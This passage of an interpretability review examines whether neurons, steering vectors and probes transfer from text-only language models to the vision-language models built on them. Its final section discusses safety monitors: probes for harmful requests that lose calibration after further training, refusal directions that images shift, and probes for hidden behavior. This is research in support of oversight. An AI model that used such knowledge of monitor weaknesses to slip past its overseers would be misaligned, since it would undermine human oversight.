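Part of LLaVA's larger gap may have little to do with images. Training the other layers cut its score on CommonsenseQA from 60.5% to 41.9% and on MMLU from 41.6% to 35.5%, while its scores on the other text benchmarks hardly changed. In both tests, the model has to choose an answer letter, so it may have become worse at doing that. The OneVision result avoids this problem, but OneVision's developers trained the whole model on 85 million image-text pairs before the second stage, so its early and late layers had probably adapted to images already.

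Palacios and colleagues also found that training the middle layers helped more on benchmarks that depend more on the image, with a rank correlation of about 0.5 in both models. They measured this dependence by how much of its score a model loses without the image. LLaVA-7B, for example, loses 5% of its score on ScienceQA and 70% on the English version of MMBench.

The trained layers can also be spread through the backbone instead of forming a continuous middle block. In *Activating Distributed Visual Region within LLMs for Efficient and Effective Vision-Language Training* (2024), training eight evenly spaced layers of a Llama 3 8B backbone worked nearly as well as training all of them and better than the other selections of eight. Training only the top layers worked worst. This agrees with Palacios and colleagues about the late layers, but suggests that a few trained layers in the middle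 may be enough.

Layers left out of selective training keep the text model's weights. In the version of LLaVA-7B in which only layers 6–16 were trained, any language or culture neurons in layers 0–5 are therefore the same units as in the text model, with the same activations on plain text. Layers 17–31 also keep their weights, but the trained layers change their input.

Llama-3.2-Vision-90B depends on its middle layers to process images, even though its developers left the language weights unchanged and trained only the image encoder and the added cross-attention layers. The model reached 103.5% of its full performance with only the cross-attention between layers 10 and 65 active, but 39.5% with only the cross-attention outside that range.

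### Limiting changes neuron by neuron

Full training can damage abilities that the text model already had. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NeuPAT*, reduced this damage by deciding separately for each neuron how far it may change. They scored every feed-forward neuron on 2,048 text prompts and again on 2,048 prompts with images:

score = length of the output direction × root mean square of the activation

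Unlike a firing rate, this score reflects activation strength and counts negative values. In each layer, the researchers kept the smallest group of neurons that made up 80% of the total score for text, and did the same for images. Suppose a layer has four neurons, with text scores of 5, 3, 1 and 1 and image scores of 1, 5, 3 and 1. The first two neurons make up 80% of the text total, and the second and third make up 80% of the image total. During training, the first neuron stays frozen because it matters mainly for text. The second matters for both, so a penalty keeps its weights close to their original values. The third and fourth can change freely.

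In Qwen3-4B, about 45% of neurons were important for both kinds of prompt, 20% mainly for text, 20% mainly for images and 15% for neither. All four groups appeared throughout the network. In some other backbones, their shares varied more in the early layers. Because the 80% rule applies to each layer separately, these shares cannot show which layers matter most for text or images.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Average on 11 language benchmarks | Average on 5 image benchmarks |
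|---|---|---|
| Original text model | 48.99 | – |
| All neurons trained | 43.92 | 60.98 |
| All neurons frozen | 49.48 | 58.61 |
| Same four groups, neurons assigned at random | 46.84 | 59.92 |
| NeuPAT | 49.06 | 61.05 |

NeuPAT restored the language average without lowering the image average, but the score on a set of difficult mathematics problems rose only from 50.4 to 56.4, still below the original model's 64.6. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ordinary training lowered the language average from 44.86 to 39.71, and NeuPAT raised it to 43.83.

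Random assignment of neurons regained 2.9 of the 5.1 points recovered in Qwen3-4B, so more than half of the recovery does not depend on choosing the right neurons. Two of the 11 tests, bAbI and DROP, account for about three-fifths of NeuPAT's remaining advantage over random assignment. Jin and colleagues describe the groups as approximations based on how neurons respond, not as causal explanations.

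The version with frozen neurons is more informative about inheritance. Its image average is only 2.4 points lower than with full training, so most of what these benchmarks measure doesn't require changing the neurons' weights. Its language scores differ slightly from the original model's, which suggests that other weights changed, perhaps those in attention.

### Are the early culture neurons used?

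Culture neurons in Qwen2.5-VL-7B cluster in layer 0 and layers 6–8. Zhao and colleagues selected them by firing rates pooled over image and text positions, which favors neurons that respond to images. Suppose a prompt has 256 image tokens and 100 text tokens. One neuron fires on 30% of image tokens for Norway and 10% for the next-highest culture, and on 5% of text tokens for both. Its pooled rates are 23.0% and 8.6%, a lead of 14.4 points. A second neuron with the image and text rates swapped leads by only 5.6 points. With 1,024 image tokens, the leads would be 18.2 and 1.8 points.

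Many of the neurons were probably selected for their activity at image positions, where models perform almost as well without the early layers. An early neuron could therefore respond selectively to Norwegian photographs without contributing to the answer.

The objection is strongest for layer 0. Layers 6–8 are about a quarter of the way through Qwen2.5-VL-7B, as is the most damaging window in LLaVA-7B, but the sensitive layers in Qwen2.5-VL-3B begin nearly two-fifths of the way through. Chowdhury and colleagues' results for the 7B model don't settle the matter, because they report how much computation they removed but not the exact layers.

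Text positions may still need the early layers. CVQA's answer options include local names such as "tilgul", and a layer 0 neuron that helps assemble that name from word pieces could be both selective for India and necessary for the answer. But such neurons may be a minority of those selected, because pooled firing rates give them little weight.

In the ablations, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a self-cross gap of 4.88 points, so at least some of the selected neurons affect its answers. But the ablations zeroed these neurons at all positions and in all layers, so the effect may come from text positions or from deeper neurons.

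Even if zeroing neurons at early image positions caused a selective loss, that would not prove that the model needs those neurons. A neuron that fires often on Norwegian photographs adds more to the vectors for those photographs, so zeroing it disturbs those vectors most. Later layers then receive vectors unlike any in training, whereas skipping a whole layer removes all its contributions together. In Chowdhury and colleagues' tests at image positions, replacing outputs with their average worked better than zeroing them, so zeroing may exaggerate a neuron's importance.

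The skipping results are also too coarse to rule out a real contribution, because they allow a loss of up to 10% of what the image adds on general benchmarks. The loss from zeroing culture neurons was not much larger, at roughly a sixth of the model's accuracy above guessing. Questions about an unfamiliar dish may also depend more on early image processing than the average benchmark question does.

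### Separating positions and layers

Researchers could first calculate firing rates separately for image and text positions and use each set to select culture neurons. If the clusters in layer 0 and layers 6–8 appear only with the image rates, they reflect how the backbone responds to photographs. If they also appear with the text rates, the early neurons also respond to words in the questions and options.

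The next step would be to ablate the selected neurons in four separate runs, one for each combination of layer range (0–8 or 9–27) and token position (image or text). Replacing each activation with its average over all cultures would remove the cultural signal with less disruption than zeroing it. If the neurons in layers 0–8 are selective at image positions but unused there, ablating them at those positions should produce no self-cross gap, while at least one of the other runs should produce a clear one.

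The test would need more questions than Zhao and colleagues used. If the 4.88-point gap were split equally among the four runs, each would show about 1.2 points, only twice the standard error of roughly 0.6. Counting all changed answers, not just those that went from correct to incorrect, would make small effects easier to detect.

A check that takes less work is to run CVQA on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the image vectors skipping layers 0–8. If accuracy doesn't drop for any culture, the model doesn't need the early neurons at image positions. Zeroing the early culture neurons with the skip in place would then affect only text positions, so any remaining self-cross gap would have to come from the text.

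## Shared neurons and transfer between related models

Neuron indices can be compared only between models with a common ancestor, so testing whether individual neurons were inherited requires related models. Ancestry also affects whether a probe or steering vector made for one model can work in another.

### Why neuron numbers depend on ancestry

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, write out the argument for gated feed-forward blocks. Let P be a matrix that reorders the entries of a list. Apply it to the rows of G and U, and apply the matching reordering to the columns of D:

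D Pᵀ [ SiLU(PGx) ⊙ PUx ] = D Pᵀ P [ SiLU(Gx) ⊙ Ux ] = D [ SiLU(Gx) ⊙ Ux ]

The first step works because SiLU and ⊙ act on each entry separately, so reordering before or after them gives the same result. The second step works because Pᵀ undoes P. The reordered block therefore computes the same function, although every neuron can have a new index.

Training doesn't favor any order of neurons either. Developers usually draw the starting weights of all neurons in a layer from the same random distribution, and the usual update rules don't depend on a neuron's number. A training run that produces a neuron for French text at number 12 is as likely as one that produces the same neuron at number 4,000. If two separately trained models with the dimensions of Qwen2.5-7B learned exactly the same neurons, on average only one neuron per layer would have the same number in both, or 28 out of 530,432 in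 total.

Further training, by contrast, starts with neurons already in a set order, and nothing about it should change that order. Zhu and colleagues tested this on 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture. For each pair of models, they matched the neurons of a layer one to one by the similarity of their weights or activations, then checked whether matched neurons tended to have the same number in both models. The test identified all 69 related pairs. One of the related models was Llemma, which was trained on 750 billion tokens beyond Llama 2's. The researchers also trained two models on the same data, starting from different random weights, and the test found no relation between them.

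This shows that shared ancestry is clearly detectable, but not how many neurons keep the same number. Llama 7B has 32 layers of 11,008 neurons, so the test is extremely sensitive. Even if only a tenth of the neurons in each layer matched the neuron with the same number and the rest matched at random, the combined p-value would be below 10⁻³⁰⁸, the lower limit of the researchers' software. Qwen2.5-VL's multimodal training was also more than three times as long as Llemma's extra training. Running the matching step on Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B would give the share of neurons whose best match has the same number. The version that uses only weights needs no test data.

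The same test could confirm that Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B began from separate random weights. If they did, the similarity between the culture profiles of Pangea and Qwen2.5-VL cannot extend to individual neurons matched by index.

A developer could also hide a model's origin by reordering its neurons after training. To detect this, Zhu and colleagues match the two models' neurons twice, once by their gate readings and once by their up readings. A reordering has to move a neuron's gate and up parts together, so in related models the two matchings agree even if the neurons are numbered differently. An auditor could then use the matching to translate the old neuron numbers into the new ones.

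### Neurons that recur in separate training runs

Some neurons have close counterparts in independently trained models, though at different indices. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 models with the same architecture and training data but different random initializations. For each neuron in one model, they searched each of the other models for the neuron whose activations correlated most strongly with its own over 100 million tokens.

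With tens of thousands of candidates, the best correlation can be fairly high by chance. The researchers therefore repeated the search after mixing each layer's neurons at random, and subtracted this baseline from the original correlation. For example, if a neuron's best matches have an average correlation of 0.75, and its best matches among the mixed neurons average 0.20, its excess correlation is 0.55. They called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, a cut-off they say has no principled basis.

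In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed, compared with 4.16% in GPT-2 Small. Gurnee and colleagues chose these conditions to favor agreement, so models with different data or architectures presumably share even fewer.

A neuron's best match usually lay at a similar depth in the other model. Two models can therefore have similar depth profiles without a common ancestor, so a shared profile is weaker evidence of inheritance. The universal neurons include some that respond to places in Canada, Japan or Latin America, and many that are always active on text in languages other than English. Language and region neurons can therefore arise independently in each training run.

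A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025), tracked five copies of GPT-2 Small during training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.7% after 100,000 steps to 5.7% after 300,000. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, and over 90% were in the last two layers. This is some evidence that individual neurons keep their role as training continues, at least when the training data stay the same.

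Nandan and colleagues also report that zeroing the universal neurons changed the models' predictions far more than zeroing the others. They describe the comparison group as all the non-universal neurons, about 95% of the total, and say that zeroing it had a minimal effect. It is hard to believe that a language model could lose that many neurons with so little effect, so the group was probably smaller than described.

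### Two descendants of Qwen2.5-7B

In *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared numbered units in models with a common ancestor. Their main pair is Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a text model for mathematics, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Both started from Qwen2.5-7B, and neither was derived from the other.

A unit in this study is a row or column of a weight matrix, in either the feed-forward block or the query, key and value matrices of attention. The researchers estimated each unit's importance by how much its layer's output changes when the unit is zeroed. The inputs were written arithmetic problems for the text model and geometry problems with diagrams for the vision-language model, each including the model's own worked solution. A unit qualified only if its importance exceeded a threshold on every input.

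This selected 5,370 units in one model and 5,645 in the other, with 4,703 in both, or 74.5% of the 6,312 distinct units. Most of the shared units are in the attention keys, the vectors that determine how strongly other tokens attend to a token. They appear in nearly all layers, with clusters before layer 6 and after layer 20.

Other pairs gave similar figures:

| Vision-language model | Text model | Shared units | Share of all selected units |
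|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 4,703 | 74.5% |
| Idefics3-8B | DeepSeek-LLaMA3-8B | 5,069 | 71.5% |
| InternVL2.5-4B | Qwen2.5-3B-GRPO | 2,967 | 71.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-3B-GRPO | 2,645 | 68.3% |
| LLaVA-Next-8B | DeepSeek-LLaMA3-8B | 5,146 | 48.0% |

Cui and colleagues treat the last pair as having different backbones, and see its overlap as a sign of universal units that do not depend on a particular architecture. But LLaVA-Next-8B uses Llama 3 8B, and DeepSeek's model evidently descends from Llama 3.1 8B, a later release with the same architecture. If Meta developed Llama 3.1 8B from Llama 3 8B, the pair is related, though more distantly than Idefics3 and DeepSeek's model are. The matching test of Zhu and colleagues could settle this too.

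### How much overlap to expect by chance

If two selections of sizes a and b fall at random among N units, they share a × b / N units on average. Spread over as many units as Qwen2.5-7B has feed-forward neurons, the two selections would share

5,370 × 5,645 / 530,432 ≈ 57.

Adding the attention units to the pool would make this number smaller still. By this standard, 4,703 shared units is an enormous overlap.

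But the selected units are mostly keys, and there are few of those. Each layer of Qwen2.5-7B has 512 key units, so the whole model has 14,336. If both selections fell entirely among them, the expected overlap would be

5,370 × 5,645 / 14,336 ≈ 2,100,

or about 24% of all selected units. The observed 74.5% is still far higher, but two-fifths of the raw number of shared units could then come from a common preference for keys.

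Clustering by layer raises the baseline further. If both selections were confined to the keys of layers 0–5 and 21–27, they would share about 4,550 units by chance. The real selections are less concentrated, so the true baseline must be lower. Calculating it would require the number of selected units in each layer and each matrix.

Unlike feed-forward neurons, key units cannot be reordered freely without changing what the model computes. Qwen models encode a token's position by rotating pairs of entries in the query and key vectors, each pair at its own speed, so a key unit's index has some meaning even in a model trained from scratch. Two unrelated models might both rely on the slowly rotating pairs, for instance, because these change less with distance between tokens. No random baseline captures this effect, but running the same selection on an unrelated model with the same dimensions would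 show how much of the overlap comes from the architecture.

The architecture may also explain why keys dominate the selection. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 query heads in each layer but only four sets of keys, so each key unit serves seven heads. Zeroing a key unit disturbs all seven, which makes the unit more likely to pass an importance threshold.

### What the shared units do

The requirement that a unit matter on every input nearly rules out concept-specific neurons. A neuron for Brazilian culture would have little effect on most geometry problems, and even a neuron for triangles would fail the requirement on a problem about circles. The units that meet it tend to be ones the model needs for any subject.

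The ablations fit this reading. Cui and colleagues zeroed the shared units in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and compared the result with zeroing equally many random units from the same layers and matrices:

| Benchmark | Intact | Shared units zeroed | Random units zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista (visual mathematics), step-by-step answers | 48.8 | 0.0 | 36.4 |
| ScienceQA | 54.5 | 0.0 | 45.6 |
| POPE | 86.2 | 0.0 | 75.9 |
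| MME (perception and reasoning, total points) | 1,681 | 0 | 1,510 |

The results support the researchers' conclusion that the shared units are necessary for multi-step inference, but not their conclusion that the units are specific to it. POPE's yes-or-no questions about objects in pictures take little inference, and guessing would score about 50%, so a score of zero means that the model no longer gave usable answers. Removing units that every sentence depends on would also cause this.

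To identify what individual units represent, Cui and colleagues amplified them and recorded which tokens then appeared most often in the output. For one feed-forward unit in layer 14 of the mathematics model, these tokens were related to numbers and algebra. For one in layer 10, they included words such as "cube" and "square". By their count, 96.3% of the units examined in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 80.4% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B were related to mathematics. However, a model solving mathematics problems produces many numbers and mathematical terms whichever unit is amplified, so the percentages would be more informative if compared with those for randomly chosen units.

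The study is therefore good evidence that the two siblings inherited general-purpose units. Since they were trained on different material, the simplest explanation for their shared units is that Qwen2.5-7B already had them. Running the same selection on Qwen2.5-7B would confirm this. Training could still have reassigned language or culture neurons in either sibling without affecting these results.

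### Merging weights on the shared units

Cui and colleagues then used the overlap to transfer mathematical ability from the text model to its multimodal sibling. For each weight matrix, they subtracted the vision-language model's weights from the text model's:

Δ = W(text) − W(vision-language)

They simplified Δ to a low-rank approximation, which keeps only its strongest patterns, and set it to zero everywhere except at the shared units. Finally, they added a fraction β of what remained to the vision-language model:

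W(new) = W(vision-language) + β · mask(Δ simplified)

If a shared unit has a weight of 0.50 in the vision-language model and 0.70 in the text model, the difference is 0.20. With β at 0.5, and ignoring the simplification, the new weight is 0.60. A weight of 0.50 in an unshared unit would not change.

Subtracting weights entry by entry makes sense only if equally numbered units correspond, so a successful merge is itself evidence of common numbering. The table shows scores before and after merging:

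| Model | MathVista, step-by-step | MathVista, solution | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 52.6 → 55.2 | 50.8 → 55.5 | 52.5 → 75.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.8 → 53.3 | 37.5 → 42.1 | 54.5 → 55.4 |
| InternVL2.5-4B | 60.4 → 60.6 | 61.6 → 61.3 | 97.4 → 97.3 |
| Idefics3-8B | 50.1 → 50.4 | 50.3 → 51.1 | 25.9 → 40.5 |
| LLaVA-Next-8B | 35.8 → 36.5 | 36.0 → 36.2 | 74.4 → 74.6 |

Almost all the gains in mathematics were in the two Qwen2.5-VL models. Scores on POPE and the college-level test MMMU barely changed in any model. On MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, InternVL2.5-4B rose from 0% to 18.6%. Guessing on multiple-choice questions would score above zero, so the merge may have done more to make the model's answers readable than to improve its reasoning.

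It is also unclear how much the choice of method or units contributes to the gains. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, three other merging methods raised the MathVista solution score to between 42.7 and 44.1, slightly above the new method, which reached 42.1 but did best on step-by-step answers. The most informative control would apply the same merge to an equal number of unshared units from the same matrices. If that worked as well, the gains would come from the sibling models' common numbering of units, not from the particular units selected in both.

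*VFA* (2026) applies weight merging to languages without selecting units. It fine-tunes a text-only backbone on multilingual text, records how every weight changed, and combines this change with the one multimodal training made to the same backbone. Across five multimodal models, performance improved on six multilingual benchmarks, and the models kept their general multimodal and text abilities. Because both changes are measured from the same backbone, this is closer to a test of inheritance than a comparison of sibling models is. The results suggest that an update learned for the backbone's neurons still has a similar effect in the multimodal model, but they don't show which neurons are responsible.

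### Steering with vectors from the text backbone

Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested whether steering vectors computed in text-only models keep their function when added to the vision-language models built on them. The text-only models were Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the backbones of two PaliGemma 2 models, and Llama 3.1 8B, the backbone of Idefics3.

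In one example, they added the direction for "red" from a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B to the image positions in layer 20 of PaliGemma 2 10B while the model processed an image of a yellow-orange square. As they increased the strength, the model's most likely answer changed to orange and then to red.

For the main experiments, they wrote short sentences that each contain a word for a visual concept, such as a number or a spatial relation. They then computed a vector for the concept in three ways:

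- **Mean shift** is the average residual-stream vector at the concept words minus the average at other words in the same sentences.
- **The probe vector** comes from a linear classifier trained to separate the two groups of words, and points towards the concept words.
- **The autoencoder vector** is the average of sparse-autoencoder features that are active on the concept words and that another language model judged relevant.

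The intervention adds a multiple of the vector v to the residual stream h at one layer, at the image positions, the text positions or both:

h → h + αv

Gan and colleagues chose the layer and the strength α on 500 to 600 questions from CV-Bench, a test of visual understanding, and measured accuracy on 150 others. The table gives the best result over the three choices of positions for questions about spatial relations:

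| Model | Intact | Autoencoder | Mean shift | Better prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 3B | 76.0 | 82.0 | 83.3 | 74.0 |
| PaliGemma 2 10B | 79.3 | 79.3 | 83.3 | 77.3 |
| Idefics3-8B | 73.3 | 78.0 | 80.7 | 75.3 |

The largest gain, 7.3 points, equals 11 more correct answers out of 150. Counting improved by at most 3.3 points, or five answers. Picking the best of three options on the test questions also inflates the results a little.

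Results on five other datasets are more convincing, because the researchers kept the layers and strengths they had chosen on CV-Bench. Across the three models, mean shift raised accuracy by an average of 7.6 points, the autoencoder vectors by 6.0, the probe vectors by 3.9 and prompting by 1.0. Much of the mean-shift gain comes from CLEVR, a set of counting questions about simple shapes, on which Idefics3 rose from 59.8% to 94.0%. Without CLEVR, the average gain is about 4.5 points. The unmodified Idefics3 scored higher, at 66.5%, on a harder version of the same test, so its trouble with CLEVR may not have been with counting.

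For spatial relations in PaliGemma 2 3B, adding a vector worked best at layer 5 of 26. The search covered only layers 5–20, so an earlier layer might have worked better. Batra and colleagues found their most influential spatial features for the same model in layers 4–15, which overlap with the layers searched. But the best layer for adding a vector need not be where the model normally represents the concept, because an early change can affect every later layer.

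These experiments support the idea that directions keep their function in a derived model. The clearest evidence is that a direction for red in the text model had the matching effect in the model derived from it. The accuracy gains are less specific evidence, since the vector for attributes such as color also improved answers about spatial relations. A single vector for spatial relations in general cannot tell the model whether a cup is left or right of a plate, so it must help indirectly, perhaps by making the model give more weight to position. Adding random directions, tuned with the same search, would show how much of the gain depends on the concept.

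### Steering across text and image generation

*Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, October 2026) extended the idea to UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid, models that generate text and image tokens in one sequence. For each of eight concepts, the researchers collected 100 pairs of inputs that differed in one respect, such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", or two edited versions of one AI-generated image. The steering vector was the average difference between the paired activations.

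They then added vectors found in text to the image tokens, and vice versa. Another AI model judged whether the output had moved in the intended direction. The researchers summarized these judgments across a range of vector strengths as a single score, then divided it by the score for a vector from the same modality as the tokens. A ratio of 1 means the transferred vector works as well as the same-modality one.

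| Concept | Text vector, image output | Image vector, text output |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Age | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| Color | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Size | 1.12 | 0.32 |
| Left or right | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Mean of all eight | 1.04 | 0.68 |

Ratios above 1 partly reflect weak native vectors. In Emu3.5 and Liquid, vectors found in images steered images only about half as well as they did in UniAR. Vectors from text affected images most when added to the middle layers. Vectors from images affected text most when added to early layers in UniAR and to late layers in Emu3.5 and Liquid.

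A vector for language appeared to change the cultural content of generated images. Zeng and colleagues computed the difference between English sentences and their French translations, such as "I love apples" and "J'adore des pommes", and added it while UniAR generated images. The images then included mansard roofs, Art Nouveau posters and signs in invented French-looking words. This is an informal observation in one model, but it suggests why researchers find it hard to separate language neurons from culture neurons.

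Zeng and colleagues show that one model can use similar directions for text and images, but not whether it inherits them from a text-only model. All three models use the same weights for both modalities and are trained with a single objective, predicting the next token of either kind. Such training could itself produce common directions, and the study made no comparison with a text-only parent.

They also found that text and images occupy separate regions of activation space, but the same direction can have a similar effect in each. In UniAR's middle layers, the average activation for happy images was over ten times as far from the average for happy sentences as from the average for sad images. The step from sad to happy still pointed in a similar direction in both modalities, with a cosine similarity of 0.47.

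### Reusing monitors and edits

Monitors are often linear probes, which read one direction in the residual stream and give each input a score. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. All the models were text-only, but one of the bases was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a sibling of Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

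The direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees between base model and successor, but the probes' performance barely changed. Tsatsos measured the chance that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one. This was between 0.88 and 0.93 in the base models and changed by −0.011 to +0.027 in the successors. Directions for properties unrelated to safety rotated by similar amounts, so a rotation of this size seems to be a normal result of such training.

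Simple geometry explains part of this. Under idealized conditions, if a direction turns by 30 degrees, a fixed probe keeps cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation between the two groups. In the reasoning models, the probes kept between 88% and 98%, in each case more than the angle predicts. Some of the turn was probably into directions along which the prompts hardly vary, which doesn't affect the score. The angle between the old and new directions is therefore a poor guide to whether a monitor still works. The same applies to the feature similarities measured before and after multimodal training.

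Thresholds transfer less well than rankings. In the base models, the probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. After transfer to the reasoning models, they flagged 38% to 68%. A reused probe therefore needs its threshold reset on the new model.

Images create a larger shift of this kind. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) computed the direction in several vision-language models' activations that separates refused from accepted text prompts. Steering along this direction made the models refuse harmful images more often than harmless ones, so it carries over from text to images. However, the presence of an image alone also moved activations along it. At layer 10 of Gemma 3 4B, steering made the model refuse 96.4% of harmless images.

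Suppose a monitor raises an alarm at scores above 3, harmless text scores 1, and harmful text scores 5. If any image raises the score by 4, a harmless photograph also scores 5. D'Incà and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the average activation for images of random plain colors, which would lower the photograph's score to 1. They found these directions in the multimodal models, not in the text-only parents, so a monitor built from a parent model would need this correction and a test of whether multimodal training preserved the direction.

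Reuse is also limited between text-only models. Tsatsos cites earlier work in which probes for hidden behavior transferred only between models with the same base. In the studies he reviews, a sparse autoencoder trained on the base version of Mistral 7B worked almost as well on the chat version as one trained for it, but one trained on the base version of the first Gemma 2B reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly.

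If an old probe fails, the model may still encode the information that the probe detected. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that new probes trained on models fine-tuned against a harmfulness detector separated harmful from harmless inputs about as well as probes on the original models. Retraining a probe requires labeled examples and access to the model's activations, but not a new search for the right concept.

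Edits to particular neurons depend more on inheritance than monitors do, because a neuron in the descendant model may have gained other functions or may now share its original function with other neurons. Edits to knowledge can also fail to carry over between modalities. Zeng and colleagues cite a study of models that generate both text and images, in which facts changed on the text side mostly failed to appear in the images.

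The direct test of whether language and culture neurons transfer is to select them in Qwen2.5-7B, zero the neurons with the same indices in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and measure the effect first on plain text and then on questions with photographs. The control should zero the same number of other neurons in each layer. If zeroing the French neurons selected in the text-only model impairs the vision-language model's French much more than the control does, an edit made for the first model has a good chance of working in the second. If this happens on text but not with photographs, the edit would need to be checked separately on each kind of input.
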